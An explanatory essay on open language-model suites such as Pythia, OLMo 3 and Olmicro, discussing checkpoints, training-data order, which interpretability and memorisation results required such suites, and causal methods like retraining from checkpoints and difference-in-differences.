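# The Value of Open Model Suites Across Scales for AI Safety Research

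## What an open model suite is and what comes with it

An open model suite is a set of language models that a developer trains with the same recipe at several sizes and releases for outsiders to study. Because the recipe is the same, a researcher can compare a small model with a large one and attribute most of the difference to size. The fullest releases add the training text, the order in which the models received it, and copies of each model saved during training. Researchers can use these to study when in training a behaviour appeared and what text came before it. The research group EleutherAI released the standard example, Pythia, in 2023. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the newest, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026.

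### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its predictions. A model labeled "12B" has about 12 billion of them. Some parameters are in embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and back again. In small models, these tables can hold most of the parameters. For example, Pythia's "70M" model has only 18.9 million parameters outside them.

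Training begins with random weights. At each step, a program runs a batch of text through the model and computes the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicted the text. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments, and developers usually lower it as training goes on. Pretraining, the long first phase, uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and produces a base model that simply continues text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. It commonly combines supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test. Recent recipes add two shorter phases between pretraining and post-training. One, mid-training, uses selected text, often heavy in mathematics and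 code. The other extends the context length, the number of tokens the model can take in at once.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the data order, which is the order in which the model is trained on batches of text. Two models trained on the same texts in different orders may have been trained on quite different texts by step 10,000, so differences between their checkpoints at that step may be partly due to the texts.

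Many users of suites work in interpretability, the study of the computation inside a model. Some study circuits, which are sets of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a passage. Others train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that a person can recognise what each feature represents. Both groups need the model's weights. Researchers also need checkpoints to watch a circuit form and the training data to trace its origins.

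### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which restricts their research. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), for example, gave GPT-3 half a mark for public access because OpenAI charged for the service and placed substantial limits on the research that customers could do with it. The models available through the service also differed slightly from those in OpenAI's paper, and researchers relied on an outside estimate of their sizes.

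An open-weight model has final weights that anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. The weights are enough to run the model privately, record its internal activity and train it further. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually checkpoints. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's 2025 announcement of its OLMo 3 models, uses "fully open" for models whose data, code and weights are all public.

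Real releases fall at many points between these. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first fully open model, sorts earlier models by how much was released with them. Mixtral 8x7B came with weights and a brief report. The developers of the Mosaic Pretrained Transformer described the make-up of their dataset but did not release the text, and Falcon's developers released part of theirs. Pythia and BLOOM, a multilingual family from the BigScience collaboration, were the most open, with code, checkpoints and data.

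Openness and being a suite are separate properties. A developer can release everything about a single model, which doesn't let researchers compare sizes, or release models in eight sizes with no information about how they were made.

### Three conditions for a suite

Biderman and colleagues surveyed the model families available in early 2023 and found none that met all three of their conditions: public access, training provenance and consistency across scale.

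Public access means that the models are public and were trained on public data. This excludes GPT-3. It also excludes OPT, Meta's family of nine models from 125M to 175B parameters, because Meta did not release the training dataset.

Training provenance requires more of the developer, who must release checkpoints, give every size the same data in the same order, document the training settings, and make it possible to link each checkpoint to the exact text that preceded it. GPT-2 doesn't qualify because it has only final weights. BLOOM comes much closer. Its team mostly used a known and consistent order, but when a run became unstable, they rewound it and skipped the sequences that had caused the instability. The sizes therefore received slightly different data, and no record of the differences exists.

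Consistency across scale means that the models span several orders of magnitude in size and share design decisions, which stay reasonably close to common practice for leading models. EleutherAI's own earlier family, GPT-Neo, does not meet this requirement because its members differ in tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), training code, details of architecture, and the make-up and order of the data. Researchers still commonly used them as if they were a suite.

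Using the same settings for every model in a suite can reduce quality, since the best setting for a large model may not be the best for a small one. Biderman and colleagues still gave all sizes of Pythia an arrangement of layers that earlier work advised against below 6 billion parameters, and trained models under 1 billion with batches four to eight times the usual size. They expected the small models to perform somewhat worse, but found that Pythia matched OPT models of equal size.

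### Pythia

Pythia has 16 models in eight sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.0B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each version of the data, every size received the same text in the same order.

The quantities follow from the batch size. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and each run lasts 143,000 steps:

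- 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step
- 2,097,152 × 143,000 = 299,892,736,000 tokens, or about 300 billion

EleutherAI saved a checkpoint of each model before training began and another every 1,000 steps, for 144 in all. It added ten more at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, bringing the total to 154 per model and 2,464 across the suite. The early checkpoints are closer together because a model changes fastest at the start of training, and the regular ones are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. A script rebuilds the exact contents of any batch, so a researcher can read the text a model received at any step. The release also includes what researchers need to resume training from a checkpoint on altered text, as Biderman and colleagues did in one case study.

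How often a fact appeared in a model's training depends partly on which version of the data was used. The original Pile holds 334 billion tokens, and the models trained on it stopped with about a tenth of it unused. The deduplicated copy holds 207 billion, and the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times, starting the second pass near step 98,700. Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints from shortly before and shortly after that step to study repetition.

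A preliminary version of Pythia shows how strict a controlled comparison has to be. Its 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches twice as large as the others did. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak in models up to 2.8B, but to zero in the two largest. A sudden change between 2.8B and 6.9B could therefore have come from the learning rate schedule rather than model size. EleutherAI retrained the suite with uniform settings, reran its analyses, and found that the results did not change significantly.

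Some irregularities remain across model sizes. The peak learning rate falls as size increases, as is normal practice, and depth does not rise steadily. The 1.0B model has 16 layers, while the 410M model has 24. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the number of parameters outside the embedding tables. These counts range from 18.9 million to 11.3 billion, a factor of about 600. More seriously, the original release has only one run for each size and data version, so it cannot show how much a result would vary with another seed. The group estimated that 25 seeds would cost roughly 10 million dollars.

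### OLMo 3

OLMo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 at 7B and 32B parameters, records training stages that Pythia lacks, since Pythia consists of base models with a single phase of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset that went into the finished models.

The base models go through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and long-context extension on 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B). They then branch into Think models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Another 7B branch, RL-Zero, skips the first two of these steps and applies reinforcement learning to the base model. Ai2 published the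 data for each stage, both the tokens it trained on and the larger pools it selected them from.

Researchers already use these intermediate stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses OLMo 3 checkpoints from step 0 to step 1,413,814 of pretraining and others from the two later base stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, uses the base, fine-tuned, preference-trained and final Instruct versions at both sizes. The most demanding test of the release is *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google team repeated the 7B model's pretraining and mid-training from scratch with different software and chips, and matched the original on both the loss curve and held-out measures. The attempt would probably have failed if the release's documentation had left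 out important steps.

OLMo 3 is weak as a suite, though, because it has only two sizes, less than a factor of five apart, and the models differ in several other ways. Ettinger and colleagues report batches of 4 million tokens for the 7B model and 8 million for the 32B, and peak learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0006. The 7B model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and the 32B on 5.5 trillion, because the team cut the larger run short. Each choice makes sense for producing a good model, but together they mean that any contrast between the two models could have several explanations.

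### Olmicro

Ai2's Olmicro suite returns to Pythia's plan, with five sizes (275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B) that share the same architecture and the same three stages of base training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives two main reasons for a successor to Pythia. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and Pythia's context length is 2,048 tokens, while Olmicro's reaches 64,000. The MMLU score is the more serious limitation, because researchers can't study when an ability emerges in models that never acquire it.

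*Olmicro* (2026), a summary of Ai2's technical report posted on the Korean PyTorch forum, adds that the same Pythia model solves under 5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, uses a standard transformer design, and was trained in a single stage. The report also notes that most good small models are released only as final weights, while the strong fully open families, such as OLMo 3, Marin and Apertus, start at around 7B parameters, which makes pretraining experiments expensive.

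Olmicro combines recurrent and attention layers in a repeating block of four Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, followed by one attention layer. Attention layers use every earlier token, so their memory use grows with the length of the text, while recurrent layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* notes that Qwen and Kimi models also use Gated DeltaNet, so this design brings the suite closer to current practice. It also complicates comparison with Pythia. The 275M model has only two attention layers, and if a known attention circuit is missing from it, the architecture, the data or the much longer training could explain its absence.

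The release contains 1,707 checkpoints across the five models and three stages, or about 340 per model. Ai2 saved them every 1,000 steps, except during context extension for the four smaller sizes, when it saved them every 5,000. An optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages from earlier steps. In OLMo 3 these carry over from stage to stage, but in Olmicro the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each stage, and the next stage starts with only the weights and a fresh optimizer. A researcher can therefore begin a new mid-training run from any pretraining checkpoint using Ai2's procedure. Ai2 also reports post-training experiments, but it released only the base models, so the suite has no official assistant or reasoning model to study.

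The table compares these designs with the older families. The checkpoint counts for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM come from Biderman and colleagues (2023), who used the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family.

| Family | Sizes | Training data | Checkpoints per model | What differs between sizes, besides size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4, from 124M to 1.5B | Not released | 1 | Hard to check without the data |
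| GPT-Neo | 6, from 125M to 20B | Public | 30 | Tokenizer, code, data and its order |
| OPT | 9, from 125M to 175B | Not released | 2 | Hard to check without the data |
| BLOOM | 5, from 560M to 176B | On application | 8 | Small, unrecorded differences in data |
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | Public | 154 | Tokens per parameter |
| OLMo 3 | 2, 7B and 32B | Public | Many, from every stage | Batch size, learning rate, number of tokens |
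| Olmicro | 5, from 275M to 2.7B | Public | About 340 on average | Number of tokens |

### Where the definition is hard to apply

Many families look like suites on a download page. Whether they can serve as one depends on the comparison a researcher has in mind.

When a small model is made from a larger one, comparing the two no longer shows how models of different sizes learn independently. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger "teacher"; in pruning, the developer removes parts of a trained model and keeps the rest. According to the *Olmicro* summary, the small models in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 were distilled, which mixes the teacher's influence into any comparison by size. If the small and large models share a bias, the small one may have learned it from text, as the large one did, or copied it from its teacher. Pruning is a worse problem for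 interpretability because the small model can inherit a circuit from the large one, so finding the circuit at both sizes is poor evidence that training tends to produce it.

Qwen, Llama and Gemma models come in many sizes, but usually only their final weights are released. Researchers can still compare the finished models with one another, subject to the doubts about distillation, but they cannot compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints or its behaviour with its training text. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B does not even have a released base model, so outside researchers cannot measure what post-training changed.

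Undisclosed training data can undermine results that seem unrelated to it. Ettinger and colleagues observe that leading public experiments on reinforcement learning start from open-weight models whose developers disclose neither pretraining nor mid-training data. If the mid-training data included the test questions, spurious rewards may raise the score as much as correct ones. An experimenter who cannot search that data has no direct way to rule this out.

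A developer that doesn't save checkpoints during training can't fully recover them later. Ai2 reran the start of training for a finished model to produce early checkpoints, saving one every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, according to the notes to *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. Although Ai2 had all its own code and data and used the same architecture and starting weights, the new checkpoints are not identical to those of the original run.

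NVIDIA discloses more than most companies and has published part of the training data for its Nemotron models, but Ettinger and colleagues class Nemotron Nano as open-weight. For much research, that classification is right. With only part of the data, researchers can show that a passage was in the training text but not that it was absent, and their count of how often a fact occurred is only a minimum. They therefore cannot compare text the model was trained on with text it was not, as studies of memorisation require. They also cannot rerun the training with a single change.

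The last case is Olmicro itself, whose token budget grows with model size. Ai2 pretrained each model on 2,000 tokens per parameter outside the embedding tables, so the budgets run from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model (275M) to 5.07 trillion, twelve times as many, for the largest (2.7B). Any two finished models therefore differ in the amount of pretraining text as well as in size. Comparing checkpoints at equal token counts only partly solves this, because the 2.7B model's learning rate was still far from zero at 423 billion tokens, while the 275M model had completed its schedule.

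Pythia made the opposite choice and trained every model on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest received about 15,900 tokens per parameter outside the embedding tables and the largest about 26. It therefore lacks finished models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, which forecasters want to compare. A trend through Olmicro's four smaller models did closely predict the benchmark average of the fifth. However, even Olmicro holds the ratio steady only in pretraining. Mid-training and context extension add the same 200 billion tokens at every size, which is nearly a third of all the text the 275M model received and less than 4% of the total for the 2.7B model.

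## How much past research needed an open suite

A study can depend on an open suite in three ways. It may have used the suite when any model of similar size would have worked. The suite may have saved the researchers the cost of a training run they could have done themselves. Or the study may have been impossible without the suite. Only the third kind of dependence supports a strong claim for the value of suites, and citation counts can't identify it because they show, at most, that a suite was used.

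*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of what happens inside a model when the prompt contradicts a fact from training. It first tests the original study's two main models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and then Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison needs only the three finished models, not Pythia's checkpoints or data order, but the paper counts towards Pythia's citations just as a study of Pythia's training history would.

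Different parts of one paper can also depend on a suite to different degrees. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) looks for the components that handle syntax in Pythia and Gemma 3 models. It uses activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one sentence with its activity on a nearly identical sentence and measures how the output changes. This takes only final weights, so Gemma could have replaced Pythia. But the paper also compares six Pythia checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, to see how the mechanism develops. It uses Pythia for this comparison because of the suite's shared data order, and Gemma could not have replaced it.

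*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares how a mechanism develops in training runs with different seeds, and finds striking consistency between the seeds of each model. This comparison requires a full set of checkpoints for every seed, so the original Pythia release, with a single run of each model, would not have been enough.

Whether a study would have been impossible without an open suite depends on the budget, because anyone with enough money can train a private one. Biderman and colleagues' estimate for 25 seeds implies that repeating Pythia once would cost about 400,000 dollars, which few university groups could afford. Very small models cost much less to train. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained four models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, and each took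 about 21 hours on a single graphics processor. When models of that size are enough to study a question, a ready-made suite is convenient but not necessary, though even these runs relied on EleutherAI's published data and its order.

### Well-known results by the access they required

The table below sorts eleven results by the least access each needed, which is often less than the researchers had. Several appear in the short history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) described induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the indirect-object circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Nanda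 and colleagues (2023) worked out how a toy model does modular arithmetic, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

The scaling laws come from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022). The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) translates a model's activity at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through Pythia's training. Carlini and colleagues (2022) measured how much models of different sizes repeat their training text word for word, and Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast which passages a large model would memorise.

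| Result | Models studied | Least access that would suffice | Role of an open suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit | GPT-2 small | Final weights of one model | None |
| Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet | One closed model | Final weights of one model | None |
| Tuned lens | Several open families, including Pythia | Final weights of one model | Made wider tests cheaper |
| Kaplan scaling laws | OpenAI's own | Several sizes | None (private models) |
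| Hoffmann scaling laws | DeepMind's own | Several sizes, each with several amounts of text | None (private models) |
| Modular arithmetic | A toy model | Checkpoints of one tiny model | None |
| Induction heads | Mostly Anthropic's own | Checkpoints at several sizes | None (private suite) |
| Circuit tracking | Pythia | Checkpoints at several sizes | Impossible without one |
| Development of the readout (He and colleagues) | Pythia and OLMo 2 | Closely spaced early checkpoints | Impossible without one |
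| Memorisation by size | GPT-Neo | Several sizes and the training text | A flawed suite was enough |
| Memorisation forecasts | Pythia | Several sizes, checkpoints and known data order | Impossible without one |

Some of these placements are open to dispute, including the one for induction heads. Finding an induction head and showing what it does requires only the final weights of one model. But Olsson and colleagues made the larger claim that the heads form just as models abruptly get better at using earlier text, and that this happens in models of many sizes. That claim needs training checkpoints from models of different sizes, so the work depended on a suite, though one that only Anthropic could use.

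The tuned lens could go one row group lower in the table, because researchers can build it for any open-weight model by training a small translator for each layer and leaving the model unchanged. However, one of the paper's secondary tests compares the layer at which a prediction settles with the point in training at which Pythia 12B learned the example. Without training checkpoints, the paper would have lost this test but kept its method, so the table lists Pythia as a saving.

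Scaling laws are based on comparisons between model sizes, so an open suite can help outsiders test them, but it could not have replaced the experiments behind the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, varied the amount of text for each size, and matched the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. Nobody would have released these runs for general use. Pythia's models were all trained on the same number of tokens, and their mid-run checkpoints are poor substitutes for finished short runs because the learning rate is still high.

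Measuring how memorisation changes with scale requires less from a model suite than forecasting memorisation does. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models repeat more of their training text, even though they used the GPT-Neo family, which fails the consistency condition. The trend was large enough to detect despite the family's inconsistencies, but they did need the training text to check the models' output against. Forecasting also requires the data order, because a checkpoint cannot have memorised a passage it has not yet been trained on, and researchers need the order to identify those passages.

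Kaplan, Hoffmann, Olsson and Wang all published before the 2023 Pythia paper, so their work could not have depended on Pythia, though they might have used it if it had existed.

### Discoveries on private models

The table contains plenty of evidence for scepticism about open suites. The field would still have most of its founding ideas if no developer had ever released a suite. Laboratories discovered scaling laws and induction heads on models they had trained themselves. When Anthropic first applied sparse autoencoders to a model at the scale of a commercial product, nobody outside the company could download that model. Research on the best-known circuit needed only one small model, which OpenAI had released in 2019.

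The usual reply is that outsiders could not check or extend the private work. For example, when Besiroglu and colleagues tried to check one of the three methods in the Hoffmann scaling laws paper in 2024, they had to reconstruct the data points from a published figure, and found that the published formula fitted those points poorly. Outsiders can read Anthropic's descriptions of Claude 3 Sonnet's features but cannot run the autoencoders on text they choose, so they can't search for cases where a feature responds to something other than what its label describes.

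Outsiders can sometimes test a laboratory's method without access to its models. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested cross-layer transcoders, a tool from Anthropic that describes a model's computation as interactions between sparse features. Goodfire trained them on GPT-2 small and checked whether they recovered the circuit that the model uses to complete a range of years with a later year, which earlier researchers had already described well. This tests the tool but cannot confirm what Anthropic found with it in its own models. It also required only the final weights of one small model. Much of the reply is therefore an argument for open weights, and it supports suites only where the private finding was about training or size.

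Induction heads are such a finding, and public checkpoints have since raised a question about when they form. He and colleagues studied the readout, the learned matrix that turns a model's last internal state into a score for every possible next token. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. So when researchers date an ability from a model's outputs, they may be finding when the readout could express it rather than when the model acquired it. He and colleagues point out that the induction-head change, at roughly 1–2% of training in large models, falls close to the period in which Pythia's readout reorganises. They did not re-date induction heads, so their result is a reason for caution about the original timing but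 does not refute it. Outsiders could raise this question only because they had checkpoints from the right period.

### Usage counts

There appears to be no count of the models used across all interpretability research. The closest is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) account for 62%. Most of the 140 articles classed as mechanistic in the review analyse fully trained models, although a fair number follow development during training.

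These percentages probably overstate the concentration in other areas, because syntax researchers adopted BERT early and had less reason to move on than people who study reasoning or deception. Still, the general pattern is familiar, and interpretability researchers regard the narrow range of models they study as an unsolved problem. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open questions. A suite widens the range only partly, since a circuit that appears in every Pythia model and checkpoint has still appeared in only one architecture and one collection of text.

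*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to a model's weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67% of them and examined its internals in 27%, or about 70 papers. None of the eight model families in the sample, which include GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen, has open pretraining data. The team chose the families by downloads and leaderboard performance, so the sample can't show how common open suites are, but it does show that researchers studied model internals without them. In a comparison set of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompt the models, so releasing a model's weights seems to make more new kinds of research possible than any later step toward openness.

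Newer figures show the same pattern. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which covers science at large, finds that 44.0% of the 2026 papers that rely on a single model family use an open-weight one, and half of those use Alibaba's Qwen. Google's Gemma appears in 1.9% of the single-family papers. Both families are released without training histories. This includes Gemma 3, the models for which Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build OLMo, names seven fully open releases as important for research and lists alongside them seven that are open only in their weights, from OPT to Qwen3.5.

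Ai2 argues in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its paper on the second OLMo generation, that open-weight models are only the final products of long development pipelines and are insufficient by themselves for many kinds of research on how models behave. This limitation appears to affect a modest share of research. Of the papers studied in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), 48.7% concern running finished models and 36.1% concern adapting or analyzing them after training. Only 13.3% focus on pretraining, where checkpoints and data matter most.

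That last figure is hard to interpret, because researchers choose questions that the available models let them answer. If nobody can study Llama's pretraining, there will be few papers about it, and a count of papers will make the subject look unimportant. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about their own sample, saying they expect that missing data shaped what researchers examined. Usage counts can therefore show that only a minority of studies use suites, but they are weak evidence of how much research is missing because suites weren't available.

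EleutherAI's official page for *pythia-12b*, the largest Pythia model, showed 133,722 downloads in the previous month when it was archived in July 2026. That is a lot for a three-year-old model that its developers never meant for deployment and that many newer models of similar size outperform. But like citations, downloads measure use rather than need, and this count covers only one of the suite's sixteen models and combines researchers' downloads with those of automated tests that fetch the same files repeatedly.

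### How few suites fit one precise question

A better way to judge whether a study needed an open suite is to ask which suites it could have used. He et al. reported this for their work on the readout. They wanted to follow each token's row of weights from checkpoint to checkpoint, so they needed a tokenizer that stayed fixed, output weights they could load, and enough checkpoints around step 1,000 to see the early changes.

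He and colleagues chose Pythia as the main family because its models share a tokenizer and data order and have dense early checkpoints. They used OLMo 2 as a check on a different architecture, but did not place it on the same scale of sizes as Pythia because its tokenizer, data, optimizer and schedule also differ. They considered nine other public suites and gave a reason for rejecting each.

| Suite | Reason for rejection |
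|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (April 2024) | Fewer checkpoints before step 1,000 than OLMo 2 |
| OLMo 3 | No pretraining checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| LLM360 Amber | Checkpoint names give a running number instead of the training step |
| LLM360 Crystal | Separate versions for each training phase, custom loading, code mixed into the data |
| Cerebras-GPT Intermediate | No documented schedule of early steps, and some variants need custom loading |
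| OpenLLaMA previews | Few checkpoints, all from after step 1,000 |
| TinyLlama | First intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000 |
| SmolLM3 | Checkpoints 40,000 steps apart |
| Tri | Wide gaps between checkpoints, and multilingual data that would need new controls |

Some of these reasons for excluding models are stronger than others. Amber and Crystal were excluded for convenience, since a researcher could, with some work, convert Amber's running numbers into training steps or write the code to load Crystal. The study was impossible on TinyLlama and SmolLM3 because nobody can supply their missing checkpoints now.

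In all three Pythia sizes that He and colleagues tested, the readout changed most between step 512 and about step 1,600, which is 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. The spacing mattered so much because a suite with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps has only one snapshot in that interval. EleutherAI added Pythia's checkpoints at steps 0 to 512 only when it retrained the suite, so the preliminary version would have failed the same test as OLMo 3.

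The check on OLMo 2 was less clear. The largest change fell between steps 9,000 and 28,000 and was not reliably distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12, compared with 0.005 to 0.04 in Pythia). The firmest dates from He and colleagues therefore come from one suite with one training recipe. If OLMo 3 develops on a similar timetable to OLMo 2, its lack of checkpoints before step 1,000 would have mattered less than they had reason to expect when they selected their models. Olmicro, which appeared too late for their list, adds a second family of sizes, but it shows early training in less detail because Ai2 saved its pretraining checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

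## Testing what causes a model's behaviour

A researcher who asks what causes a model's behaviour may be looking for the component that produces an output or for the part of training that gave the model the behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The nurse said that" with "she". To find the component, a researcher can change the activity of one part of the network while the model runs, for example by activation patching, and check whether "she" becomes less likely. This might reveal an attention head that carries information from "nurse" to the position where the model predicts the pronoun. This experiment needs only the final weights. But the head does not explain why the model connects nurses with women. The explanation probably lies in the training text, and changing a finished model's activity cannot show how the model would have turned out on different text.

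Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most interpretability research stops at asking which components of a model produce a behaviour. They argue that asking why the model developed the behaviour is more useful to science, because an account of the training process can apply to every model that process produces. The two questions also call for different methods, and Barez and colleagues review causal checks on circuits separately from methods for attributing behaviour to training data.

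It is hard to learn the effect of training by comparing models that already exist, because they differ in many ways. If an 8B model from one company gives fewer stereotyped answers than a 1B model from another, the reason might be size, but it could also be the training text, tokenizer, architecture, learning rate or post-training, which probably differ too. Adding more models to the comparison is of limited help, because newer models tend to be larger and also more heavily tuned and trained on better-filtered data. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues make the same point about comparing two training datasets, because too many things change together and even the order of the data may affect a model's biases.

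A suite removes most of these differences between its sizes. But to test the effect of training text, researchers need models of the same size that differ only in that text, or a substitute for such a pair. They can retrain the end of a run on altered text, use the known order of the data, or train matched models with some text planted or removed. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can make.

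### Retraining from a checkpoint

The Pythia paper includes an experiment on whether the frequency of masculine and feminine pronouns in training text affects gender bias. Biderman and colleagues resumed training the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models, in the versions trained on deduplicated data, from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, using the optimizer's saved state. The models received the same text in the same order as in the original run, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones for these last 10,000 or so steps, or 7% of training. They also ran a longer version on the 1.4B model only, covering the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

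The original model serves as the control. It is identical to the retrained model up to the checkpoint, and was then trained on the same documents with their pronouns unchanged. The team compared the two models on WinoBias, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation, and CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences.

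On WinoBias, the preference for stereotyped pronouns fell at every size. The 6.9B model went further than the others and favoured pronouns that went against the stereotype. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The team's explanation is that larger models learn correlations in their training text more strongly, so changing the text affects them more. Scores on LAMBADA, a general test of language modelling, changed little.

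This is good evidence that pronoun frequency influences these scores, since the experiment changed nothing else. The experiment measures a late correction, because the change came after 79% or 93% of training, when the learning rate was already low. It does not show how the models would have turned out if they had trained on the altered text from the start. Another weakness is that neither benchmark was designed for models that generate text. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated so much during training that the team could not tell whether the model's bias or the test was unstable.

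Repeating the last 7% of a run takes about 7% of the original computation, which makes the design practical even at 6.9B parameters. This saving applies only to text seen late in training, since an experiment on text from the first tenth would mean repeating almost the whole run. The design also depends on an unusually complete release. Without the optimizer's state and the exact remaining batches, a researcher could still train the checkpoint further, but the result would differ from the original model for reasons unrelated to the pronouns.

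### Data order as a natural experiment

Researchers can answer some questions without any new training. EleutherAI shuffled Pythia's training data, so each passage came early or late by chance. Researchers who know where each passage fell can therefore compare early and late passages much as they would compare groups in a randomised trial.

Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether models memorise late text more than early text. They had expected this might happen because a model has less time to absorb recent text into its general knowledge. They gave Pythia 12B the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then compared the number of memorised sequences in each batch of 512 with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often events occur when they happen independently at a constant rate. The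 counts fit the distribution extremely well, with and without deduplication of the training data. They concluded that a text's position in training had little effect on memorisation, and that a developer could not prevent memorisation by placing sensitive text at the start or end.

However, this comparison would easily miss a gradual trend, because it measures how widely the counts vary, not their order. Suppose the average were 10 memorised sequences per batch. If the rate rose steadily from 9 at the start of training to 11 at the end, the variance of the counts would increase only from 10 to about 10.3, which would be hard to see in a plot.

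*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) studied the same models with a more sensitive measure and reached a different answer. It defines memorisation as a causal effect, calculated as how well the model predicts a passage at a given checkpoint minus how well it would have predicted the passage at that point without having trained on it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, because the model did train on the passage. Researchers can estimate it by training many models with and without the passage, but that takes a lot of compute and shows how an architecture memorises on average, which may differ from how the particular model being studied does.

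They instead used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. The numbers below are invented to show how it works. They are average log-likelihoods, which are higher (closer to zero) when the model assigns a text a higher probability.

| | Checkpoint before training on the first group | Checkpoint after | Gain |
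|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the model trained on in between | −120 | −114 | 6 |
| Comparable texts it never trained on | −118 | −116 | 2 |

The unseen texts gained 2 units because the model got better at language in general. The trained-on texts gained 6, so the estimated effect of training on them is 6 − 2 = 4. With natural logarithms, a gain of 4 makes a text about 55 times as probable. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would have given −114 − (−116) = 2, which is too low because the trained-on texts were harder to predict from the start.

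The estimate assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had trained on neither. This "parallel trends" assumption would fail if, for example, the trained-on group contained more computer code and the model was improving quickly at code. The estimate also assumes that a text has no effect on the model before the model trains on it. Near-copies earlier in the data could make that untrue, which is one reason to use the deduplicated models, as Lesci and colleagues did. The method gives an average for a group of texts and does not measure how well the model memorised any one of them.

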